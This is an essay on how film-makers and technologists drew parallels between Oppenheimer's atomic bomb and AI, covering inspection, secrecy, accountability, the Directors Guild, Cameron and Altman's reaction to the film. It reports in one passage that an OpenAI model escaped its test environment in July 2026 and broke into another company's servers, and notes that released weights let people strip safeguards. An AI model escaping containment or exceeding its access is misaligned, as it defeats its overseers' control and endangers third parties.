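*Nolan highlights 'parallels' between Oppenheimer and AI experts* (Milmo, 2023) reports why Nolan doubted that AI could be controlled like nuclear weapons. Nolan argued that nuclear weapons are very difficult to build, and that Oppenheimer spent $2 billion and used thousands of people across America to make the first ones. A country that wants a bomb needs a large industrial programme, which other countries can spot fairly easily, so international surveillance is possible. Nolan didn't believe that "any of that" held for AI, which "doesn't require massive industrial processes", so he found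 it "a bit tricky" to apply the same principles.

He was not especially enthusiastic about nuclear control either. He said that Oppenheimer's call for it had "sort of come true", but that the weapons had still spread widely. He also called the United Nations a "very diminished" force. This objection is separate from the one about factories, which concerned the difficulty of finding a hidden AI project, even for a strong UN. A weak UN could also fail to act against a project that everybody can see.

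The history gives more support to his doubts about institutions. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, political scientist Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss the Baruch Plan. The plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of the raw materials for bombs and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. It failed even though only one country had built the weapon, so the technical conditions for control were about as good as they would ever be. One of the reviewed works concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. According to the same work, the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from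 getting nuclear weapons.

Governments therefore have to want inspections as well as be able to see a weapons programme. In 1946 they didn't want inspections on the terms available.

### Can inspectors see an AI project?

Nolan's claim that AI needs no massive industrial process was already doubtful for the most capable models in 2023, and it has become less accurate since. Companies now train these models in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, or many more. These sites use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal charity, had the Memphis, Tennessee, data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI photographed from a plane. The pictures showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had applied for permits for only 15. A government with satellites should be able to gather similar evidence.

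The chips offer a second way to keep track, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Hatz finds that researchers increasingly treat chips the way nuclear agencies treat enriched uranium and plutonium, as the scarce ingredient that an inspector can follow. One proposal in her review, "Chips for Peace", takes its name from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Member countries would regulate their own frontier labs, share the benefits of AI widely, and jointly restrict the supply of chips to non-members. Critics have long objected that the nuclear system lets a club of advanced countries decide what everyone else may have, and this proposal would do the same.

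An inspector would also learn less from counting chips than from weighing uranium. Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, so a large unexplained stock of it is alarming. A hall full of AI chips may be used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model, and the two uses look alike from outside. An inspector would need to know how the chips were being used, which companies guard closely. Hatz lists other differences that critics of the analogy raise, such as AI's use throughout the economy and the disagreement about how dangerous it is.

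Cheaper training helps Nolan's case. At the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which competed with the leading American models of the day. DeepSeek reported that it had trained the model on 2,048 chips in under two months for about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. An installation with that many chips is still substantial, but it is much easier to overlook than the site in Memphis. An agency that set its threshold by the size of the largest projects would have missed it. The agency would have to keep lowering the threshold as methods improved, and each time it would have more sites to inspect.

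Open release is a bigger problem for inspectors. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, and the smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Many laptops have that much, and nobody can inspect them all. Someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished product and needs only a computer that can run it. Nuclear technology has no real equivalent, because even a physicist with a perfect bomb design still needs uranium.

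Nolan was wrong about how the most powerful models are developed, but largely right about what happens once their weights are public.

Nolan's scepticism is also a reasonable use of the nuclear comparison. Hatz argues that it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy won't work for AI, and that the analogy does not need the two technologies to be very similar. But she selected works that set out to learn from nuclear history, so her sample leans towards people who find it instructive.

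### Keeping the knowledge in, or letting it out

If inspection is difficult, one could try to keep knowledge about AI secret, or give up and publish it. Nolan thought that both "boxing in" the knowledge and releasing it were poor answers. His doubts about secrecy fit with what he had told Mecklin about the bomb, that nobody can withdraw knowledge once it is out.

The nuclear record offers little support for secrecy. Physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep quiet about fission before the war, but according to a study that Hatz reviews, his success was limited or ambiguous at best. Soviet spies later got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. In another of her sources, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that AI companies with security as good as that at Los Alamos would still leak their main ideas, and that rivals would stay close behind. Secrecy can also make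 an organisation worse at thinking about what it is doing, and it makes it harder for countries to trust one another.

Releasing the knowledge complicates Nolan's other argument, about accountability. If a company keeps its model on its own computers, it can see how customers use it, and there is somebody to hold accountable. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards and use the altered model for fraud. That person is clearly responsible but may be impossible to find, and the company will say that it had nothing to do with the fraud. Nolan would presumably hold both responsible, though he didn't say how much blame belongs to a company that gives its model away.

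### A tool for film-makers

Despite these concerns, Nolan told *WIRED* that the machine learning behind deepfakes, which realistically imitate real people's faces and voices, was a great advance for visual effects and sound. He was optimistic about AI as long as people treated it as a tool and stayed responsible for how they used it.

Nolan had little wish to use the tool he was praising. He had insisted on creating the Trinity explosion without computer graphics, and in November 2023 he told Andersen that computer graphics are "inherently a bit distancing and safe". He thought the first atomic explosion should frighten the audience, and felt that only photographs of real things would do that.

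Andersen interviewed Nolan in Washington the day after the Federation of American Scientists, which counts Oppenheimer among its founders, gave him an award. On stage Nolan had "briefly jousted" with the Republican senator Todd Young about regulating AI. In the interview, Nolan said Oppenheimer seemed to have believed that people would not really understand the bomb until somebody used it. He called this an extreme rationalisation and said that very smart people "can find a way to make anything make sense". If he is right, an AI company's sincere and well-argued reasons for going ahead are not much of a safeguard.

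### As head of the Directors Guild

In September 2025 the Directors Guild elected Nolan president unopposed. The union has more than 19,500 members (DGA, 2025). Since then he has talked about AI mostly as a question of contracts and copyright.

In early February 2026, Nolan told the trade site Deadline that directors had "excellent protections, but that's not enough", according to *Christopher Nolan Says Directors Aren’t Entirely Protected Against AI*. He also brought up Disney's deal with OpenAI, and wanted directors to "have a voice" in how the industry uses AI. Later that year the guild negotiated a four-year contract with the studios, and its board unanimously recommended it to the members. Lefèvre reports that the contract keeps AI-generated footage under the director's control. That makes directors accountable in practice, because they can't blame the software for footage they chose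 to include.

He was more combative in July 2026, while promoting *The Odyssey*, his film of Homer's epic. In an interview with the French YouTuber Hugo Décrypte, he called AI a Trojan horse made of glass, with the Greeks visible inside. Film-News's *Christopher Nolan: 'AI is a transparent Trojan horse'* reports that he also urged people to be sceptical about the motives of those offering it. By that comparison, people who accept AI could not claim, as the Trojans could, that they had been tricked.

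In the same interview he said he had never seen a technology advance so fast and be "so completely rejected by the public". This is hard to defend as a description of AI in general, given how fast ChatGPT had gained users, but it makes more sense for AI-made video, which was his example. He was pleased that people of his children's age dismissed it as "AI slop". Lindsay (2026), in *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'*, reports that he made a similar case about young audiences and praised two young directors, Kane Parsons and Curry Barker, for their practical ingenuity. AInauten's *Christopher Nolan says people ‘disdain’ AI* reports that he called the idea of AI replacing humans "nonsense" and expected big films shot on location to survive.

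In 2023 Nolan had worried that producers would hide behind AI, but by November 2026 he was pressing the studios to defend their films against AI companies. *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that he praised the "excellent language and guardrails" that the Directors Guild and the studios had agreed on, but said that the guild was now "holding the studios to account for protecting their copyrights". "We can't do that," he added. According to *Christopher Nolan says studios must protect films from AI recreations*, he warned that this protection was "down to the studios". American studios normally own the copyright in the films they pay for, so a director whose work turns up in an AI model usually has no right to sue over the copying and needs the studio to act.

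## The biographer, the lead actor and James Cameron

Nolan wanted people to answer for what their systems do. Kai Bird, who wrote *American Prometheus* with Martin Sherwin, worried more that the people who understand a technology would keep quiet about it. James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, also compared AI to nuclear weapons in July 2023, though not in connection with Nolan's film. In 2025, he complained that the film avoided showing Hiroshima.

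### Kai Bird on scientists who keep quiet

Bird made his argument in a guest essay for the *New York Times* on 17 July 2023, four days before the film opened, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *The tragedy of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023). Most of the essay is about the 1954 hearing, and only one paragraph deals with AI. Bird argues that Oppenheimer used his fame after the war to speak against the arms race, and that the officials he had opposed stripped him of his clearance and humiliated him. Other scientists took this as a warning not to "stand up in the political arena as public intellectuals". Bird calls this the real tragedy of the case, because it damaged the country's ability to debate science honestly. He sees the result in the public's distrust of health officials during the pandemic. He writes that AI is about to change how people live and work, but that the country still isn't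 having the informed conversation with "its innovators" that it needs to regulate the technology wisely.

Bird repeated the argument in interviews. In PBS's *Kai Bird on the Triumph and Tragedy of Robert Oppenheimer* (2023), he told Walter Isaacson that America had few scientists who could explain policy choices in plain English, a talent that had helped Oppenheimer get the job at Los Alamos. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Destroyer of Worlds* (2023), he said that scientists had trained themselves to stay in a "very narrow lane" and left the debate to politicians, who often have no expertise.

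Bird also told Isaacson that Oppenheimer would want AI regulated if he were alive. That is a reasonable guess, given Oppenheimer's campaign for international inspections after the war. Bird recalled a speech from late 1945 in which Oppenheimer warned that the bomb was cheap, that the physics was no secret and that any country, however poor, could build one. Nolan told the *Guardian* almost the opposite, that bombs are hard to make and so easy to police. Oppenheimer exaggerated how easy it would be, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. But he wanted inspections because he expected bombs to spread easily, whereas Nolan doubted that inspections could work for AI because it could spread easily.

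Bird didn't apply Oppenheimer's advice against the hydrogen bomb to AI. Doing so would mean leaving certain AI systems unbuilt, which is closer to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter than to ordinary regulation. Bird admires Oppenheimer for opposing the weapon, but he writes in the same essay that one cannot "halt the scientific quest". The two positions are compatible, because physics would have continued without the hydrogen bomb. Together they raise the question of whether AI research could also continue without the most dangerous systems.

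### Whether anyone silenced the AI scientists

Bird's history is partly right. Jess Phoenix, who interviewed him for the Union of Concerned Scientists, went further than he did, claiming that the hearing kept scientists out of political activism for more than 60 years. Her own organisation is a counterexample, since scientists and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded it in 1969, partly to protest against military research. In 1958, four years after the hearing, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear tests signed by thousands of scientists. But these people spoke from outside the government. Bird's claim is more convincing about official advisers, who had seen what could happen to one who opposed a weapon his employers wanted.

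The silenced scientist is a poor description of AI in 2023, when governments listened to AI executives and researchers, though they did not always do what they were asked. Altman had testified to the Senate in May, and Biden hosted the seven companies at the White House four days after Bird's essay appeared. On 25 July, the day the Union of Concerned Scientists published its interview, a Senate subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

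Bird also writes in his essay that politicians should listen more to Altman and the physicists Kip Thorne and Michio Kaku. Neither physicist is an AI researcher, and Altman runs a company. Bird told Isaacson that officials turned on Oppenheimer because his opposition to new weapons threatened the budgets of the Defense Department, the air force and the navy. Oppenheimer had no product to sell, while Altman was advising governments on how to regulate his own products. Altman's advice might still have been good, but politicians had a reason to check it that did not apply to Oppenheimer's.

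Some critics thought this difference made the comparison invalid. In *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project*, an opinion piece from that July, Kim and Lesher argued that duty and patriotism had driven the nuclear scientists, whereas greed was driving AI. This gives duty too much credit, since it led scientists to build a weapon that killed well over 100,000 people. It is also a little unfair to AI researchers, some of whom could have earned a good living elsewhere. But motives affect whom the public should trust, and on that point Kim and Lesher have a better case than Bird.

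Bird's parallel is more apt for employees. Hinton was 75 and had a Turing Award when he left Google and spoke out, so he risked less than a younger researcher would. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it. It dropped the terms after the press reported them. No government or hearing was involved, but people with inside knowledge can still learn that they stand to lose a lot by speaking, which is the effect Bird describes.

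In the week of the release, Bird met Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and endorsed his proposal to bar AI from launching nuclear weapons. According to Fox News, Markey and three members of the House had introduced the bill in April to turn an existing Pentagon policy into law. The bill would require a human to be "in the loop" for any decision to use nuclear weapons. Markey was more wary of the innovators than Bird was. In Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, published on 27 July, he wrote that decisions about AI "cannot be left to tech companies alone" and should centre on the communities most vulnerable to harm from it.

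### Cillian Murphy and James Cameron

Cillian Murphy, the Irish actor who plays Oppenheimer, told AFP that the present is also a moment in history. His remark fits Nolan's comparison but adds no claim about AI.

On 18 July, the day the UN Security Council met on AI, the Canadian broadcaster CTV asked Cameron about the recent warnings from AI researchers. He was in Ottawa to open an exhibition about his deep-sea expeditions. CTV News' *'I warned you guys in 1984,' 'Terminator' filmmaker James Cameron says* reports that he said he "absolutely" shared their concern. He considered the military use of AI the biggest danger and expected "the equivalent of a nuclear arms race", in which each side builds AI weapons because it is sure the other will. In his scenario, computers fight a battle too quickly for humans to step in, and nobody can de-escalate.

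The speed of the fighting is the most useful part of this argument because it could be dangerous even if the AI does exactly what its makers want. Nuclear weapons already leave leaders very little time to decide. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, appeared with Cameron on CNN's *Amanpour* (2025) and recalled how Russia mistook a Scandinavian research rocket for an American missile in 1995. He said that at a tenser moment, leaders with about five minutes to decide could make a terrible mistake. People had time to recognise the error in 1995, but two automated systems reacting to each other might not give them any.

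Cameron returned to the problem in a 2025 *Rolling Stone* interview. GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"* quotes him as saying that the time for decisions is so short that "it would take a superintelligence to be able to process it". He hoped people would be smart enough to keep a human involved. If he is right about the timing, a law like Markey's would guarantee less than it appears to, because the human in the loop would have to rely on the machine's analysis of the situation.

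Cameron told CTV that it matters who builds AI and why. Companies that develop it for profit are "teaching greed", he said, and those that develop it for defence are "teaching paranoia". The Manhattan Project would count as paranoia, since it began out of fear of a German bomb. Kim and Lesher treated the same motive as a point in the physicists' favour.

Cameron's best-known line from the interview, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen", is an exaggeration. *The Terminator*, released that year, is about a military computer network called Skynet that starts a nuclear war and sends a killer robot back in time. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *James Cameron tried to warn us*, doubt that he meant the film as a warning, and mention the legend that he got the idea from a fever dream. Cameron told CNN that he had added the machine superintelligence "just for fun".

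In *Terminator 2* (1991), Sarah Connor confronts Miles Dyson, the engineer whose research will lead to Skynet, and tells him that men like him built the hydrogen bomb. Dyson agrees to destroy his work and dies doing it. Cameron had put an AI developer in Oppenheimer's position 32 years before Nolan's film, and had him choose to stop. However, a visitor from the future has told Dyson exactly what his work will cause, whereas the researchers of 2023 had to choose based on forecasts that their own colleagues disputed.

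The press was still using Cameron's films to explain AI in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Kellman and Bahr report that "Skynet Day" became shorthand for the incident, and they quote his CTV interview again. The incident was closer to the plot of *The Terminator* than to the fear Cameron described in 2023, because the model was not a weapon and no army was using it.

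Cameron does not object to AI in general. The A.V. Club reports that he joined the board of Stability AI, which makes image generators, in 2024 and has been learning to use such tools for his own films. He and Nolan both distinguish AI on a film set from AI in a weapons system, though Nolan has no formal role at a company that sells AI.

### The people the film leaves out

In June 2025, Cameron told Deadline that he loved the film-making in *Oppenheimer* but found the film "a bit of a moral cop-out", according to Fox News' *James Cameron slams 'Oppenheimer' avoiding aftermath of atomic bombings on Japan*. Butt (2025), in *James Cameron calls Christopher Nolan’s Oppenheimer ‘a moral cop-out’*, also quotes him as saying that it "dodged the subject". Cameron had a competing project to promote, as he was preparing to adapt *Ghosts of Hiroshima*, Charles Pellegrino's book about atomic bomb survivors.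 By August he had softened. On CNN he called *Oppenheimer* powerful, declined to criticise it, and guessed that Nolan had decided Hiroshima was "a whole other film" that he couldn't do justice to in one scene.

Nolan had explained in 2023 why the film doesn't show the bombings. According to NBC, he told a New York audience that leaving Oppenheimer's experience "would betray the terms of the storytelling". He pointed out that Oppenheimer learned of the bombings from the radio like everybody else. He also discussed the choice with Bird. The Playlist reports that Nolan was partly following the biography, which stays close to Oppenheimer because Bird and his co-author had written about Hiroshima elsewhere, and that Nolan thought horror could be just as powerful off screen.

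This is a good reason not to cut to Hiroshima on the morning of 6 August, but it doesn't fully explain why the victims are missing, because Oppenheimer thought about them. His last secretary at Los Alamos told Bird that after the Trinity test he had walked to work muttering "those poor little people". Bird worked out that in the same week Oppenheimer was instructing the bomber crews on the height at which the explosion would do the most damage. In the film, he imagines a burned woman, one of his own colleagues, in a cheering crowd at Los Alamos, and later looks away from pictures of the victims while the camera stays on his face.

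The Conversation also criticizes leaving Hiroshima to the imagination because American audiences have seen little that would help them picture it. Hollywood made many films about nuclear apocalypse between the 1950s and the 1980s, but almost none showed people who looked or sounded like real survivors. The article adds that the fear of bombs one day falling on the United States overshadows what the bombs had already done in Japan. Critics made much the same complaint about AI that summer, arguing that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing harms.

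Cameron's criticism also applies to AI, though he did not make that connection. When people compare an AI executive to Oppenheimer, they are usually asking what the executive knew, felt and should do next. Thorpe (2023), who wrote a study of Oppenheimer, thinks Oppenheimer's life gives people "a human-scaled way" to discuss an overwhelming subject. That is useful, but it makes the builder the main character and leaves little room for the people affected. They include workers in Kenya who, as *Time* reported in January 2023, earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text to make ChatGPT safer. They also include people whom Lavender, an Israeli military system, scores from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. Israel says its analysts check the targets independently, and that check would matter more to a person with the wrong score than the programmer's conscience.

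Two people harmed by the bomb spoke about Oppenheimer on the day the film opened, in Science Friday's *Revisiting The Nuclear Age With ‘Oppenheimer’* (2023). Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the bomb hit Hiroshima, noted that he had later opposed the hydrogen bomb, but she held him personally responsible for his part in the atomic bomb. Tina Cordova campaigns for people exposed to fallout from the Trinity test in New Mexico. She said that about 15,000 people had lived within 50 miles of the site, which official accounts describe as remote and uninhabited, and that "we over-sensationalize the science and the scientists sometimes". Her case is useful for AI because the test harmed people before anyone had used the weapon in war, and a comparison that starts with the finished product and its inventor's regret would leave them out.

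The builder's point of view does suit the risk of extinction better than it suits harms that are already occurring. Nobody can interview the victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and the people who might prevent it are mostly those who build the technology or could regulate it. Journalists and senators can question witnesses to current harms.

Cameron's planned film has the opposite limitation, because it would show what the weapon did but little about who chose to build and use it. He told Salazar (2025), in *James Cameron Reveals the Colossal Challenges of his Upcoming ‘Ghosts of Hiroshima’*, that it would take place mostly between 6 and 9 August 1945, largely from the ground in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and would have no scenes of politicians debating the bomb. An account of AI told only through its victims would also reveal little about who made the decisions, which would make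 it hard to support Nolan's demand that someone answer for the damage.

Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Is Christopher Nolan still telling the story of Oppenheimer in The Odyssey?* argues that Nolan's 2026 film shows the harm through the person responsible for it. His Odysseus is haunted by the slaughter that followed the trick of the wooden horse, a reckoning that the article says Oppenheimer never gets. It also recalls that President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film that shows ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri dying after an attack, and then reconsidered whether anyone could win a nuclear war. Reagan later supported policies that helped shrink the world's nuclear stockpiles, although a new Soviet leader who also wanted cuts probably mattered more than the film.

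## Altman, Musk and other executives on the film

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, saw *Oppenheimer* on its opening night. The next morning he complained that it would not make children want to become physicists, and Elon Musk agreed in one word. Many people mocked the complaint, but a few physicists took it seriously and asked what sort of film would have that effect.

### The poll and the post

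On 21 July 2023 Altman asked his Twitter followers whether to see *Barbie* or *Oppenheimer* that night. *Oppenheimer* won by 83 percent to 17, according to New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023). *Oppenheimer fails to impress ChatGPT maker Sam Altman and Twitter-owner Elon Musk* (Singh, 2023) gives the result as 82 percent to 18, out of 42,000 votes. Altman then wrote that he was "going with OPpENhAImer", whose capital letters spell OPENAI.

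In a post on 22 July, which LatestLY reprints in full, Altman wrote that he had hoped the film would make children want to be physicists, but that it "really missed the mark on that". He added "let's get that movie made!" and said he thought *The Social Network*, David Fincher's 2010 drama about Mark Zuckerberg starting Facebook, had managed it for start-up founders. Musk, who owned Twitter, replied "Indeed".

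Singh's headline overstates what either man said. Altman did not say whether he liked the film, and Musk may have meant only that somebody should make the other film.

In a separate post, Altman called the 2019 documentary *Apollo 11* "perhaps the most inspiring movie I have ever seen". The film uses NASA footage and recordings of the first Moon landing. Singh presents it as the film Altman preferred to *Oppenheimer*, but gives no date for the post and quotes nothing from it that connects the two films. If Altman did see it as a model for recruiting physicists, it is an odd one, because most of the people on screen are astronauts, engineers and flight controllers.

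Altman assumed that a film about a physicist should produce more physicists, which Nolan had not set out to do. The morning after the film opened, Altman also couldn't know how it would affect children, few of whom had seen it. It was rated R in the United States, so anyone under 17 needed to bring an adult. Aaronson mentions in the comments on his review that he took his ten-year-old daughter to *Barbie* but not to *Oppenheimer*.

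The comparison with *The Social Network* weakens the complaint. Fincher's Zuckerberg is clever, disloyal and lonely. If he could still attract people to his line of work, an unhappy Oppenheimer might do the same. But Zuckerberg ends his film as a billionaire, while Oppenheimer loses his influence and believes he may have doomed the world.

In The Mary Sue's *The Absolutely Horrific 'Oppenheimer' Takes Are Detracting From Genuine Criticism*, Rachel Leishman asks what Altman could have expected to find inspiring about a bomb that killed so many Japanese civilians. Some of the mocking replies in NDTV's *Open AI CEO Feels 'Oppenheimer' Failed To Inspire Children To Be Physicists* (2023) are aimed at Altman's own industry. One user wanted a film to teach children about the pitfalls of AI, and another wrote that *The Social Network* shows how innovative people can do harm "and still get ahead".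 A third worded a reply like a ChatGPT prompt, asking for a new version of *Oppenheimer* that would make the viewer become a physicist, with changes to the script where needed. Hollywood's striking writers feared that studios would use AI to rewrite scripts in much the same way. On the day of his poll, Altman also posted that everything creative is a remix of things that happened in the past.

Michael Nielsen, who later spoke about the Manhattan Project to an audience that included many AI researchers, replied more seriously. He called the project "a tragedy of our species, not a triumph" and thought history would probably come to see Oppenheimer as a villain, fairly or not. His objection would apply to any film that used Los Alamos to recruit scientists, however good it was.

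### What a recruiting film would look like

Chad Orzel, a physicist who writes about science for general readers, asked on his blog how to make a film that would draw children into physics. *Why You Might Want to Inspire Kids to Be Physicists*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, took up the question and started with why anyone should want more physicists, which Altman had not explained.

One reason is to discover the fundamental laws of nature. For that, the blogger suggests a film in which physics saves humanity, based on an idea of the theoretical physicist Ashoke Sen. The laws of physics as we know them may be unstable. If so, they could one day change at some point in space, and the change would spread outwards at the speed of light, destroying all life in its path. Nobody could outrun it, but the expansion of the universe carries very distant places apart faster than light can cross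 between them. If people had already sent ships far enough in different directions, the change would never reach some of them. The film would follow present-day scientists who make the plan and far-future refugees who have to carry it out.

Another reason to want physicists is that they are useful in many other fields, such as medicine and weather forecasting. But Orzel says stories about such work are mostly about engineers and other scientists. The 4gravitons blogger would solve this problem with the stereotype of the arrogant physicist who enters another field and tells the experts what they are doing wrong. In real life this often goes badly, but sometimes the physicist is right. Orzel's example is Richard Feynman, who helped work out why the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. The hero would solve mysteries like Sherlock Holmes, using a physicist's tools such as Fermi estimates,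 which are rough calculations from a few known quantities.

The Manhattan Project could have supplied such scenes. Enrico Fermi, for whom the estimates are named, judged the strength of the Trinity explosion by dropping scraps of paper and seeing how far the blast moved them. Feynman was also at Los Alamos and appears in Nolan's film, but a critic in Scientific American complains that he is little more than a pair of bongo drums. Literary Hub's *How Oppenheimer Fails to Unpack the Craft* similarly criticizes Oppenheimer's own scenes. He lectures, without subtitles, in a language he learned in six weeks, and the formulas on his blackboards are out of focus. The audience can see that he is brilliant but can't follow what he is doing. The article argues that a good film about a craft gives viewers some of the pleasure of learning it.

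These criticisms support Altman's view that the film is a poor advertisement for physics, but other scientists thought it made the work look exciting. Cruvinel Santiago and Rand (2024), in *Beyond the cinematic feat*, object that the film glorifies the Trinity test as a scientific achievement, with laughter and cheers, and doesn't fully convey the consequences. Aaronson, who also wanted more science, expected some young viewers to realise that they too could be "tormented about things that actually matter", and some people do choose a career for that reason.

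Eric Weinstein, a mathematician who used to work for the investor Peter Thiel, also responded to Altman, in a thread preserved in The Portal Wiki's *Paul Dirac*. He lists physicists who would make good protagonists, among them Dirac, Chien-Shiung Wu and Ettore Majorana, who vanished in 1938, but writes that "inspiration is not the issue", because fundamental physics has to offer a good life. His list of what is wrong runs from A to Z and starts with terrible pay and the poor odds of surviving in the profession. Several items are personal grievances about how physicists choose their theories, but the ones about pay and jobs don't depend on his opinions of string theory.

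Recent reporting from the United States suggests the same thing. *Young scientists in US reconsider their future* (Feder, 2026) finds that uncertainty about funding and visas is making young scientists, whom science has already inspired, doubt whether to go into research. *Physics departments face widespread closures* (Venzon, 2026) reports that more than 100 American colleges and universities have stopped offering a physics major since 2008. This second finding is harder to interpret. A child who loved the film might find that the local college no longer offers the major, but a college may also drop it because too few students want it, in which case a film that recruited better could help.

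### Whether films recruit anyone

People have often credited film and television with making physics popular. In 2011 the number of British students taking physics at A level, the exams that most university applicants in England sit at 18, rose 6.1 percent from the year before and 19.6 percent over five years. Several commentators quoted in Physics World's *Physics is popular again* partly credited the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the television series presented by Brian Cox, a physicist at the University of Manchester. Felix's *The "Brian Cox Effect"* (2013) reports that Manchester's surveys of its students suggested he was at least partly responsible for the rise in applications. These surveys are better evidence than guesses from national totals, but students who had chosen Cox's university were the most likely to name him.

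In a later article in The Independent, Johanna Kieniewicz of the Institute of Physics cited Nolan's 2014 film *Interstellar* as a sign that the cultural profile of physics had grown. But she said that better physics teaching in schools "underpin[s]" the increase in students. If she is right, films may help attract students only where physics is already taught well.

Exam entries in England offer a rough check on whether *Oppenheimer* affected students' choice of subjects. The figures below come from Ofqual's *Provisional entries for GCSE, AS and A level* (2026). A-level courses normally last two years, so the last column gives the month when most students would have started.

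| Summer of exam | Physics | Mathematics | All A levels | Course began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36,770 | 89,605 | 788,125 | September 2020 |
| 2023 | 35,815 | 90,845 | 806,410 | September 2021 |
| 2024 | 40,315 | 101,230 | 825,355 | September 2022 |
| 2025 | 42,025 | 105,755 | 821,875 | September 2023 |
| 2026 | 42,765 | 109,875 | 845,485 | September 2024 |

A-level physics entries rose 12.6 percent in the first summer after the film. The Royal Society (2024), using slightly different results-day figures, called the increase encouraging. But those students had chosen physics almost a year before the film opened, so it is hard to credit Nolan for the rise. Ofqual's *Provisional entries for GCSE, AS and A level* (2024) shows that entries also rose in other mathematical subjects, by 11.4 percent in mathematics, 11.8 percent in computing and 19.8 percent in further mathematics, a second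 mathematics A level for the keenest students.

The film could first have influenced students who sat their A levels in 2025. They finished their GCSEs, taken at 16, in June 2023, and could have seen the film that summer and changed their plans before term began. Physics entries rose by 4.2 percent in their year while A-level entries as a whole fell slightly, but mathematics entries rose by 4.5 percent, so the film may not explain the increase in physics. The next group had a full year to see the film, and the Academy Awards brought it more attention during that time. Physics entries rose by 1.8 percent, less than A-level entries as a whole and less than the number of 18-year-olds in England, which grew by 4.3 percent.

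These figures don't rule out a small effect, because a few hundred extra physics students would be hard to detect in a total of more than 42,000. Ofqual's *Background information for provisional entries for GCSE, AS and A level* also cautions that unusual grading during the pandemic may have affected which subjects students went on to take up to 2024, which makes comparisons between years less reliable. Altman was also talking about children, and someone who was ten in July 2023 won't reach university until about 2031. However, the 2024 jump doesn't prove him wrong, because the dates don't fit.

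Altman's claim about *The Social Network* is no easier to test. The 4gravitons blogger thinks the film did motivate people to start companies, and suggests that viewers enjoy imagining themselves with the power and ability of an amoral character, but he gives no figures. Altman was better placed than most people to notice such an effect. He was president of Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies and received about 40,000 applications a year, according to New York Magazine. Some of the founders probably told him that they loved the film, but he couldn't tell how many of them would have started a company anyway. Facebook's success was reason enough to try, and Altman had founded his first company, Loopt, about five years before the film came out.

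Even if he is right, a viewer can found a company within weeks of seeing a film, while becoming a physicist usually takes about ten years of study and then a job offer. A burst of enthusiasm is more likely to last long enough for someone to found a company than to become a physicist.

### A missed warning or an ordinary remark

Altman's post caused a stir because he ran a frontier AI lab and, seven weeks earlier, had signed the statement that compared the risk from AI with nuclear war. New York Magazine later cited the post in arguing that he was the Oppenheimer of the age, and reported that he had pointed out to journalists that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. On this reading, Nolan had made a film about a man in Altman's position, and Altman wished it had promoted science better.

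Altman's joke with the capital letters shows that he connected the film with his company before he saw it, but it hardly shows that he expected a moral lesson from it. His earlier interest in the Manhattan Project is more informative. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026), he wrote to Musk in 2015 to propose a Manhattan Project for AI, which would begin by recruiting about 50 of the most talented people. Oppenheimer was very good at persuading scientists to move to a remote mesa in New Mexico, and someone who admires him for that may ask whether a film about him would help recruit people. Altman has not disowned the comparison. When a *Vanity Fair* reporter put it to him in autumn 2026, he said that AI was the work of many scientists and engineers, but that he did not want to show false modesty.

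The wording of the post favours the more ordinary reading. Altman wrote that the film missed the mark "on that", meaning recruitment, and did not comment on its moral argument or mention AI. Critics with no stake in an AI company also thought the film neglected the science. Altman had practical reasons to want more physicists, too. He had invested $375 million in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company, and the 4gravitons blogger points out that the AI industry hires many people who trained in physics. The blogger also reports hearsay that Altman is not very interested in funding jobs for physicists.

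On balance, Altman probably understood the film's warning. Someone can take it seriously and still regret that the film may put children off physics, and leaving the warning out of one short post is weak evidence of having missed it. But Altman's critics were right to find his priorities odd. The film is largely about what scientists owe the rest of the world once their work has succeeded, and having more physicists would not have solved any of the problems Oppenheimer faced after Hiroshima. Yet the head of OpenAI used his first public comment on the film to talk about the supply of scientists.

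The same criticism could apply to Musk, who signed the letter calling for a pause in AI development and then announced his own AI company, xAI, ten days before he replied to Altman. But his reply, "Indeed," is too short to show what he thought of the film.

### The view from a San Francisco screening

Others in the technology industry shared Altman's disappointment. In *On Oppenheimer*, a conversation among the editors of the online technology magazine Reboot, Jasmine describes a private screening in San Francisco for engineers, researchers and start-up people. Afterwards she heard several versions of his complaint. People wanted more physics and engineering, and asked why Nolan had spent so long on bureaucratic procedure when he could have made scientific progress look "sexy and aspirational". She names none of them, so their seniority is unknown.

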